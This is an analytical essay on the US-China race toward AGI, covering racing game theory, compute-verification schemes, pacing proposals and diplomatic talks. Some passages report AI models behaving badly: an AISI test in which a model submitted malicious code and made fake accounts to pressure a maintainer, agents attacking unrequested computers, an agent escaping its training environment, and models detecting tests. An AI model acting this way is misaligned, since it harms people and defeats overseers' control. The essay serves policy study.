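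Research on surveillance equipment partly supports Yoo and Mueller. The economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues found in 2023 that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition AI from China, especially in years of unrest. This suggests that governments buy the technology because they already want to watch their citizens. But the government of a weak democracy may be unsure whether it can suppress a protest movement, and may try if the tools are cheap. The technology could therefore affect whether it tries to suppress protests, even without changing what it wants.

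Language models carry values more directly than cables do. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. Ding mentions that Perplexity had already retrained one of DeepSeek's open-weight models to remove its censorship. A foreign customer of a closed American model can't change it as deeply, so the developer's values may last longer in American exports than in Chinese ones.

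Washington also tries to influence what models say. Akin Gump reports that on the day Trump created the AI Exports Program, he ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first. Officials have to decide what counts as neutral, and a company that adjusted its main model to win government contracts might sell the same model in India or Germany.

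The country that leads in AI could have the most influence where a government is divided or under pressure, particularly if it attached conditions on surveillance to its exports. Norway would probably remain a democracy and Iran an autocracy whether they used American or Chinese AI. In the American draft letter described by Reuters, countries are asked to choose between suppliers and coalitions, but a country could choose the American side and still use American AI to spy on its opposition.

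### Would companies hold the pen?

Several of the rules that governments now enforce began as company policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy of applying stricter safeguards as its models gained more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon produced their own versions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish such frameworks. In 2025 the EU's code of practice and a new California law turned much of this practice into formal requirements.

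Companies have set technical standards even faster. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software. OpenAI and Google adopted it within months, and in December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a foundation that several companies support. No government voted on it, though such a standard can determine what an AI agent is able to reach and what records it leaves behind.

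Segal expects companies' standards to pre-empt or constrain some government rules. He also warns that companies could cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxes or content. AI companies already decide who can buy from them. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, although no law required it to. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore lost access under a rule made in San Francisco, and Singapore's government had no formal way to object.

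Companies can write rules quickly because they understand the systems and control access to them. But a rival can ignore rules that cost money to follow, and the company that wrote them can change its mind. The White House Accord makes its six signatories less likely to ignore shared rules. It does not cover Chinese developers or anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

Governments can also take over rule-making from companies. In June 2026, the US government took only days to block foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and China already requires companies to register their chatbots before offering them to the public. But writing a good rule is much harder than issuing an order, so if AGI arrived suddenly, a government would probably have to start with whatever rules its leading company had written for itself.

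## Does racing make the outcome worse, even for the winner?

A government deciding whether to race for AGI has to weigh the advantages of winning against the dangers of hurrying. Most supporters of racing accept these dangers are real, but they think a rival's victory would be worse.

### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing to AGI and dispute two of them. By their definition, a country races if its main aim in advanced AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own companies and tries to slow its rivals.

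| Assumption | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's answer |
|---|---|
| Companies could build AGI soon. | They accept this for the sake of argument. |
| A country that controlled AGI while its rivals did not could dominate them. | They doubt it, because the country might need a very large lead, which rivals could prevent by theft or sabotage. |
| A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that power. | They accept this for the sake of argument. |
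| A rival is racing or probably will. | They see little sign of a race so far, and they think racing could start one. |

Theft would be hard to stop. In 2025, observers generally rated AI companies' computer security at 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only level 5 would reliably keep out a top-priority operation by a rich state.

Supporters have three more reasons for speed. AGI that did what people wanted could cure diseases and make the world much richer, and delay would postpone those benefits. Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to control them, and could also use them as assistants, so slowing AI might slow safety work too. And if AI starts to speed up its own development, a small lead could quickly become decisive.

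A moral case for racing also needs the claim that the whole world would be much better off if one particular country won. Americans usually argue that a democracy would be less likely than a dictatorship to abuse the power AGI gave it.

Racing could save lives if it brought AGI sooner. About 60 million people die each year, and if AGI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. But if hurrying raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, the expected loss would be about 80 million lives, as many as in 13 years of delay, even without counting future generations. The tenth and the percentage point are invented, but if racing adds even a small risk of extinction, it would take a very large benefit to justify it.

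Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the argument about safety research. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, they reason, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more dangerous one arrives. A race might also attract more money and researchers, which would make up some of the lost time, but competing companies have a strong reason to use those resources to make their models more capable. Much safety research also tests whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a company under too much competitive pressure to stop.

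Some dangers would remain even if engineers built an AGI that obeyed its owners perfectly. The owners could use it to seize power. People might also hand over one decision after another to obedient machines, because anyone who refused would lose business to competitors. Laws and institutions can reduce these dangers, but legislatures can't speed up to match AI companies.

### How a country could lose by racing

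Rendall and colleagues warn that a rival could overtake the country that started the race, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of the AI.

At most one country can win, and the United States has no guarantee of being that country. China has other priorities and does not seem to be racing now. An openly declared American effort to build AGI first might persuade it to concentrate its scarce chips in one or two laboratories, which would make it a determined rival.

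Racing could make war more likely, even if fears of a disarming nuclear strike are mistaken. Armed forces would hand more decisions to AI, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand that could help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. A weaker state that was losing ground might now want an AI version. Satellites can't measure how good a country's AI is the way they can count its missiles, so two governments might both enter a war expecting to win. A race would also make Taiwan's chip factories more valuable to both sides.

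Rendall and colleagues admit that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government that did so would be less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

Loss of control is the danger that earlier arms races did not have. Developers train a model by rewarding its behavior, but they can't easily tell what causes that behavior. A model that behaves well in training may therefore behave differently elsewhere, and recent models can often detect when they are being tested. Some have already broken rules to complete a task. In a July 2026 test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted.

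These incidents are far less serious than a machine that no one can stop, and experts disagree about how likely such a machine is. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043. AI could seek power without getting much of it, so this is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

A race adds to the danger because the least careful competitor may determine the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one laboratory makes this mistake is about 40 percent. Even a country that raced responsibly could suffer from a disaster at a laboratory that hurried to keep up with it.

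### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs that make a race attractive also make it self-defeating. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first.

On those assumptions, China would have a strong reason for a preventive attack on an American project. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons it might not attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but it would struggle to conceal such a huge project. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time for safety.

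They make a similar argument about control. A system strong enough to defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's if it escaped human control. Only very fast progress is likely to produce such a military advantage, because rivals could copy or interrupt slower progress. But fast progress also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system.

Even a controlled superintelligence could ruin what the winner was trying to protect. The few people who commanded it would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its enemies, and they could use that advantage to stage a coup. Aschenbrenner hoped the American constitution would prevent this. But courts and legislatures can restrain a president partly because soldiers and officials may refuse illegal orders, and a superintelligence might be built to obey them.

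These arguments are strong against the claim that winning would make a country safe, but they don't prove that a government should hold back. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence instead, which the United States considers as bad as losing control because China would dominate. A government that wanted only to survive would go ahead and accept the 10 percent risk.

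The answer changes if losing control would be much worse than Chinese domination. If China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control, the United States should hold back when it considers loss of control more than two and a quarter times as bad. It should also hold back if going ahead would add more than a 10 percent risk of an equally terrible war.

People have weighed defeat by a rival against the risk of catastrophe very differently. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied the opposite. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

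### How much trust would restraint need?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoffs to show how each side of the debate sees the choice. A higher number means a better outcome for the country.

| What the two countries do | As supporters of racing see it | As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
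| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

If the supporters' numbers are right, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers are right, a country does better by racing only if its rival races. Katzke and Futerman reach the same conclusion and call the situation a trust dilemma.

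Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters, but the exact numbers determine how much a country would need to trust its rival before holding back. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 5*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is more than one third. If mutual restraint were worth 10 instead of 5, *p* would only have to be more than one eighth. The more dangerous a race is for everyone, the less certain a country has to be that its rival will hold back.

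Both countries may still keep racing, because the payoff to a country that stopped alone would fall from 1 to 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect benefits they expect from cooperation, which they describe but cannot measure. If the superpowers could not cooperate, the case for holding back would be considerably weaker.

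### A model of two teams cutting corners

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a mathematical model to explain why competitors neglect safety. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

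Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and the other team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. The follower compares two results:

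- If it cuts its safety and wins, it can expect almost *s* − *D*.
- If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*).

Cutting safety pays if *s* − *D* is larger than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore take precautions up to *D*/*e* without giving the follower a reason to undercut it:

- *s* = min(1, *D*/*e*)

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader can raise safety to only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving enmity to 0.5 lets the leader raise safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 percent, as doubling the lead would.

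Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about the race could make it more dangerous. Suppose there are two teams with enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

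When both teams' capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival knows it has to take risks to stay ahead. With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster in the last row rises to 67 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues note that their model leaves out uncertain information, varying levels of enmity between teams, and decisions that change during the race. It also leaves out theft and war between teams, and government regulation. Precautions always slow a team down in the model, whereas a real company might win customers by making its AI more reliable. The model shows which changes would make a race safer, but these simplifications mean its percentages are not forecasts.

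### Does a large lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner argued that if the United States were ahead, it could give up some of its lead by slowing down to make superintelligence safe. Anthropic also wants the United States and its allies to stay well ahead. Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI, questions Anthropic's assumption that a close race discourages responsible development, and he is not convinced that a large American lead would necessarily be safer.

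The model supports Anthropic's basic point, because a leader with a larger known lead can take more precautions without falling behind. Ding supports his doubt with a passage by Armstrong and colleagues, but that passage is about the number of teams and doesn't address whether a larger lead is safer. They found that adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

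There is a better reason for Ding's doubt than the evidence he gives. In the model, *D* is the gap between the best two teams, whatever country they are in. The closest rival of a leading American company is usually another American company, so Anthropic could not use a nine-month lead over China to slow down if OpenAI were two weeks behind. The American companies would first have to agree to slow down together, or the US government would have to make them.

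Efforts to gain a lead can also increase enmity. Ding warns that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety. If such controls increased the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the highest level of safety the leader could maintain would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

A government with a lead must also be willing to give up some of it for safety, and Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a president who would do so. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would make safety an important goal, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. When Trump responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown, he treated the lead as something to protect.

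### Would a faster race be safer?

In her volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI, when no state knows how far its rivals have got. States that can't tell whether a new technology is for attack or defence tend to assume the worst. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and came close to war over Berlin and Cuba. AI is even harder to observe than missiles. Kreps therefore thinks a shorter period of uncertainty might be safer, provided governments can see roughly how much progress others are making.

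She also expects AGI to help keep the peace. It could predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and warn leaders that they were about to misread each other. If several governments used similar systems, they might at least agree on the likely results of a move.

Miles Brundage thinks that competition will produce worse AI and leave less time to correct its mistakes. He is especially worried about a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to one another and escalate a conflict before anyone understands what is happening. The term comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and prices collapsed within minutes.

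Kreps and Brundage also expect different timelines. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so going faster could shorten a long period of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, going faster would save very little time, and developers would lose that time in the months when they most needed it.

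Kreps's argument depends on openness, and racing gives competitors a reason to be secretive. She admits that a state that revealed its progress while its rival hid its own could end up at a disadvantage. The uncertainty might not end when AGI arrives, because governments don't agree on what AGI is and would still have to guess what their rivals' systems could do.

Openness about AI capabilities might also make governments less likely to fight over AI, because they would know how close the contest was, but make their companies more likely to release something unsafe. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know each other's capabilities take more risks, but the model doesn't include war.

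Brundage's case against deliberate acceleration is the stronger one, because the harms are fairly certain and the benefits depend on rivals choosing to be open. But Kreps is right that slowing down has its own problem. If governments slowed their public projects but suspected each other of running secret ones, they could spend years in the uncertainty she fears.

### Has competition weakened safety so far?

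Some of the best evidence comes from how long companies test their models. Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, found that outside testers in 2025 typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Better testing methods could explain some of the change, but he argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be catching more faults before release. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o within days of its release because it flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said.

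Brundage notes that the 2025 safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did so. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping would do little good if less careful developers carried on. That decision is close to what Armstrong and colleagues predicted, although Anthropic also promised to publish more about the risks of its models.

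Companies and governments have sometimes put other concerns ahead of competition. Anthropic could have earned more by selling Mythos Preview widely, but held it back because of the model's hacking abilities. Washington also briefly blocked foreign access to two newer Anthropic models, though this did some harm to the American company then leading the field.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules because they fear a rival will get ahead. Abiri argues that this policy will not produce the lasting lead, faster innovation or better national security that its supporters promise.

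He is probably right about the lead, since Chinese models are only months behind. His claim that good rules often help innovation is less well supported, because much of the research behind it is about environmental rules. Carmakers had years to adapt to exhaust limits, while an AI company may release several models in one year. On security, he argues that AI could soon help small groups make biological weapons. A country that stopped checking models for this danger, or screening orders for synthetic DNA, would make itself easier to attack, however far ahead its companies were.

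Some American decisions fit Abiri's description. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked an order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters said the country needed in order to beat China. But companies dislike rules that cost them money even when they have no foreign rivals, so the race may sometimes be more an excuse for deregulation than its cause.

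The ban on state laws is also the clearest counter-example, because an appeal to the race was not enough to persuade Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and California passed its law on frontier models two months later. The dispute continued in December, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

China also gives reason to doubt that a country has to give up regulation to compete. Its companies have to register their chatbots, yet they have stayed close to their American competitors. But the registration rules are largely about political content, and a government that censors chatbots carefully may still do little to prevent a catastrophe.

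## Could the rivals agree on limits?

The United States and China might both be safer if neither rushed to build AGI, but each would need to know that the other had slowed down too. An agreement would have to settle what the two countries may not do, how each could check on the other, and what would happen if one cheated. It would also have to offer both countries something, because the one ahead would give up part of its lead and the one behind might fear never catching up.

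The kind of limit affects who gains from it. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If no model may pass a fixed ceiling for a year, the follower reaches the ceiling too and the lead disappears. If both countries work at half their present speed, the follower needs a year to reach the leader's current position, and by then the leader has advanced further. The follower should therefore prefer a ceiling, and the leader should prefer a slowdown.

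How good the checks must be depends on what a cheat could win. Let *G* be the gain from cheating in secret, *L* the loss if the other side finds out in time, and *p* the chance that it does. Cheating is a bad bet if:

- *p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If a country would gain as much from secretly breaking a treaty on limits as it would lose from being caught, any chance of discovery above 50 percent is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to be above 90 percent. Aschenbrenner dismissed such a treaty because he expected a secret lead to be decisive, but someone who expects a smaller advantage from such a lead can accept weaker checks.

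### Why AI is hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspectors could not tell civilian from military AI without learning secrets. Nuclear energy is easier to inspect because it is a small, separate part of the economy, so an inspector in a reactor learns little about the country's conventional forces or the rest of its economy. To find out what an AI model is for, an inspector might have to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular idea of copying the International Atomic Energy Agency for large AI models.

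AI also makes other weapons harder to recognise. A crewed warship needs cabins and life-support systems, but a self-steering cargo ship could carry missiles and look like any other cargo ship. Small changes could turn drones that monitor crops into military scouts.

The argument is strongest against a ban on military AI alone. If two countries limited all models above a certain size, inspectors would not need to know whether a model was for a hospital or an army. Inspectors would still need access to data centres, and both countries would have to give up the medical uses along with the military ones.

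### A cartel to label military AI

Vaynman and Volpe think governments can choose to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in underground silos to survive an attack, but kept space rockets above ground so they could carry more. This made the two easy to tell apart, although neither country had done it for arms control.

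Vaynman and Volpe propose an AI "cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would put a digital watermark in military AI, run it on special chips or isolated networks, and require it to give reasons that people can follow. They would also audit one another's systems and deny their military AI and security guarantees to outsiders who ignored the standards. The nuclear exporters who met in London in the 1970s are a partial model.

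Companies might join for commercial reasons. Makers of certified wood can charge more for it. American chemical companies accepted the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. In the scheme that keeps rebel groups from selling diamonds, customs officers in 86 countries do checks that jewellers could not do themselves. AI companies want to sell to governments, which could insist on the cartel's standards.

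But a cheat could leave the watermark off. A missing label wouldn't prove that a system is civilian, so auditors would still have to search for hidden military systems and would encounter the same secrets. A general model can also do military work without a military version, and nobody can yet reliably determine why a large model produces a particular output. Even if the labels worked, the members could keep racing to AGI as fast as before.

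Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel can work only if any secret advantage is small and brief, the first country with AGI does not gain the power to eliminate its rivals, and the rules do not weaken a member by exposing its companies' secrets. They expect the leading powers to reach AGI at nearly the same time. The cartel is therefore most feasible if AGI barely changes the balance of power, in which case the world would also need it least.

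### Slowing down the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the slowdown he called for in September. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research before AI became dangerously capable, but he did not want companies to stop training models.

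His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators would have to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, because a promise to limit the pace of development covers work that customers never see.

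*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without human oversight. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. He also wants Washington to keep its export controls while it talks to China, which would mean asking Beijing to accept limits and a chip shortage at the same time.

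Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If that lead is three to nine months, they can't slow down by the year or two he wants unless China also slows down or American companies first extend their lead.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely but objects to letting the industry police itself. When Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Outside evaluators and a law would answer part of this objection, as long as the companies do not choose the evaluators or write the law.

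### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI had its own reason to want common rules. In September one of its agents escaped from the closed environment used for training. By OpenAI's account, the company then temporarily stopped work on its strongest models, and this had "a real competitive cost". On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

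OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text:

- perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

The model reads *N* pieces of text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. If it gives the right piece a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely pieces. Better models score lower. Developers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call loss.

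Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's scores the week before. He wrote that this would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considered perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. To compare companies fairly, testers would need a common set of texts that no company had used in training.

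On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks: the score misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could manipulate it, and a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning. Developers use that later stage of training to teach a model to write code and solve scientific problems, and perplexity doesn't measure its effects.

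Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure this gap. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, abilities still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the same were true of the leading closed models, a year's normal progress would take about 23 months under a cap. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over exactly, and a cap would give companies a reason to improve everything else faster. A perplexity limit might therefore slow AI progress, but it could not stop it.

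OpenAI suggested what to measure but did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the limit.

American law could also block an agreement. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public statements are weak evidence of a secret deal, but if the companies did make one, good intentions might not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that an engineers' society could not forbid its members to compete on price, even though the society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public.

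Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Pachocki suggested that each company could adopt the common limits independently. That may carry less legal risk, but any company could then drop the limits without the others' agreement.

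### Counting chips and watching data centres

Governments could instead limit the hardware that goes into a model. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might enforce a rule on large training runs:

1. Governments keep a register of advanced chips from the factory onwards.
2. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training.
3. The developer gives inspectors a record of the whole training run.
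4. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the run, to see whether the record matches the fingerprints.

Inspectors can rely on a small random sample of chips. If 1 percent of a country's chips had been used to develop a forbidden model, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those chips.

Advanced chips are a possible choke point for controlling AI because very few factories make them. A data centre with 100,000 powerful chips also needs roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, which would be hard to hide from satellites and power companies. Software has no such choke points, and Vaynman and Volpe think AI as a whole lacks the ones that make other technologies easier to control.

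The scheme would need tamper-proof chips, and the millions already in use were not designed for it. Neither government is likely to trust a device the other designed. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden ways to track them or shut them down. Smuggled chips would be missing from the register, and China would have to open its own chip factories to foreign inspectors.

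A rule on training would also weaken over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute, so the limit would have to fall every year. The rule could also miss research done by AI agents, because the chips running them could appear to be answering customers' questions. That research may be the work that most needs monitoring.

### Building AGI together

If neither country trusts the other to build AGI, they might build it in one place that both can watch. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought have looked at a less equal model, Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States held 61 percent of Intelsat when it began in 1964, and other countries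 bought smaller shares.

Members of a joint project would be less tempted to cut corners, since they would have no rival to beat. But they would have to stop everyone else from building AGI, so they would still need to monitor chips. They would also need data centres that the host country could not take over. Finally, they would need a way to prove that the AGI obeyed the members jointly and had no hidden loyalty to one of them, which researchers do not yet know how to do.

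Staff could also take the knowledge home. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch company that supplied Urenco, a uranium enrichment project run by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which used them to build a bomb. Joint projects can also be slow. The United States and China are both members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. The members signed their agreement in 2006 and expected to start the reactor in 2016, but the project now plans to begin research in 2034.

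### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House then published its account in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published its own in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments planned a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting in or by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

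The United States and China still use different names for the subject. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), the American side said the two leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept to "artificial intelligence". *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes a summit with few breakthroughs. Xi told his hosts that AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity.

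An incident channel could help one government explain to another that an AI agent had escaped by accident and was not part of an attack, but only if the other government answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

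| Understanding | Who recorded it, and how |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI | Both governments, in separate written accounts |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in separate written accounts |
| Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Trump said so and gave no details |
| AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the Shenzhen talks |
| Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent said so on television |

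The promise about military decisions would be hard to enforce even if it were written down, because an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute has still taken part in each decision. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden made a narrower promise, that people and not AI should control the use of nuclear weapons. The White House published it the same day, but it also included no way to check compliance.

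### Would China keep its word?

Many Americans object that China would sign an agreement and then cheat. Earlier arms-control treaties suggest that this risk depends heavily on how well each side can watch the other.

| Treaty | Main check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Inspections of nuclear sites | Most members complied. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 but caught North Korea in a false declaration in 1992. |
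| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for nearly two decades. |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Satellites | The United States spotted an illegal Soviet radar in 1983. The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 and dismantled it. |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Inspectors at missile sites until 2001 | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles. By the American account, Russia began testing a banned one in 2008. |

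The ban on biological weapons is the worst precedent and the closest to AI, because a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the laboratory. They learned how big the programme was only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

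This did the United States little harm, partly because American nuclear weapons deterred the Soviet Union from using the germs. A secret AGI might be much more useful to a cheat, who could use it every day without starting a war.

China has a mixed record of keeping international agreements. After it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 magnets for uranium centrifuges. Under American pressure, China promised in 1996 not to help nuclear sites that were closed to international inspectors. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither country would hack the other's companies to steal trade secrets. Security firms saw fewer Chinese attacks for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. But China has let international inspectors into its chemical plants hundreds of times. Given this record, Washington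 has good reason to refuse a deal it can't verify, but not to assume that China would break a verifiable one.

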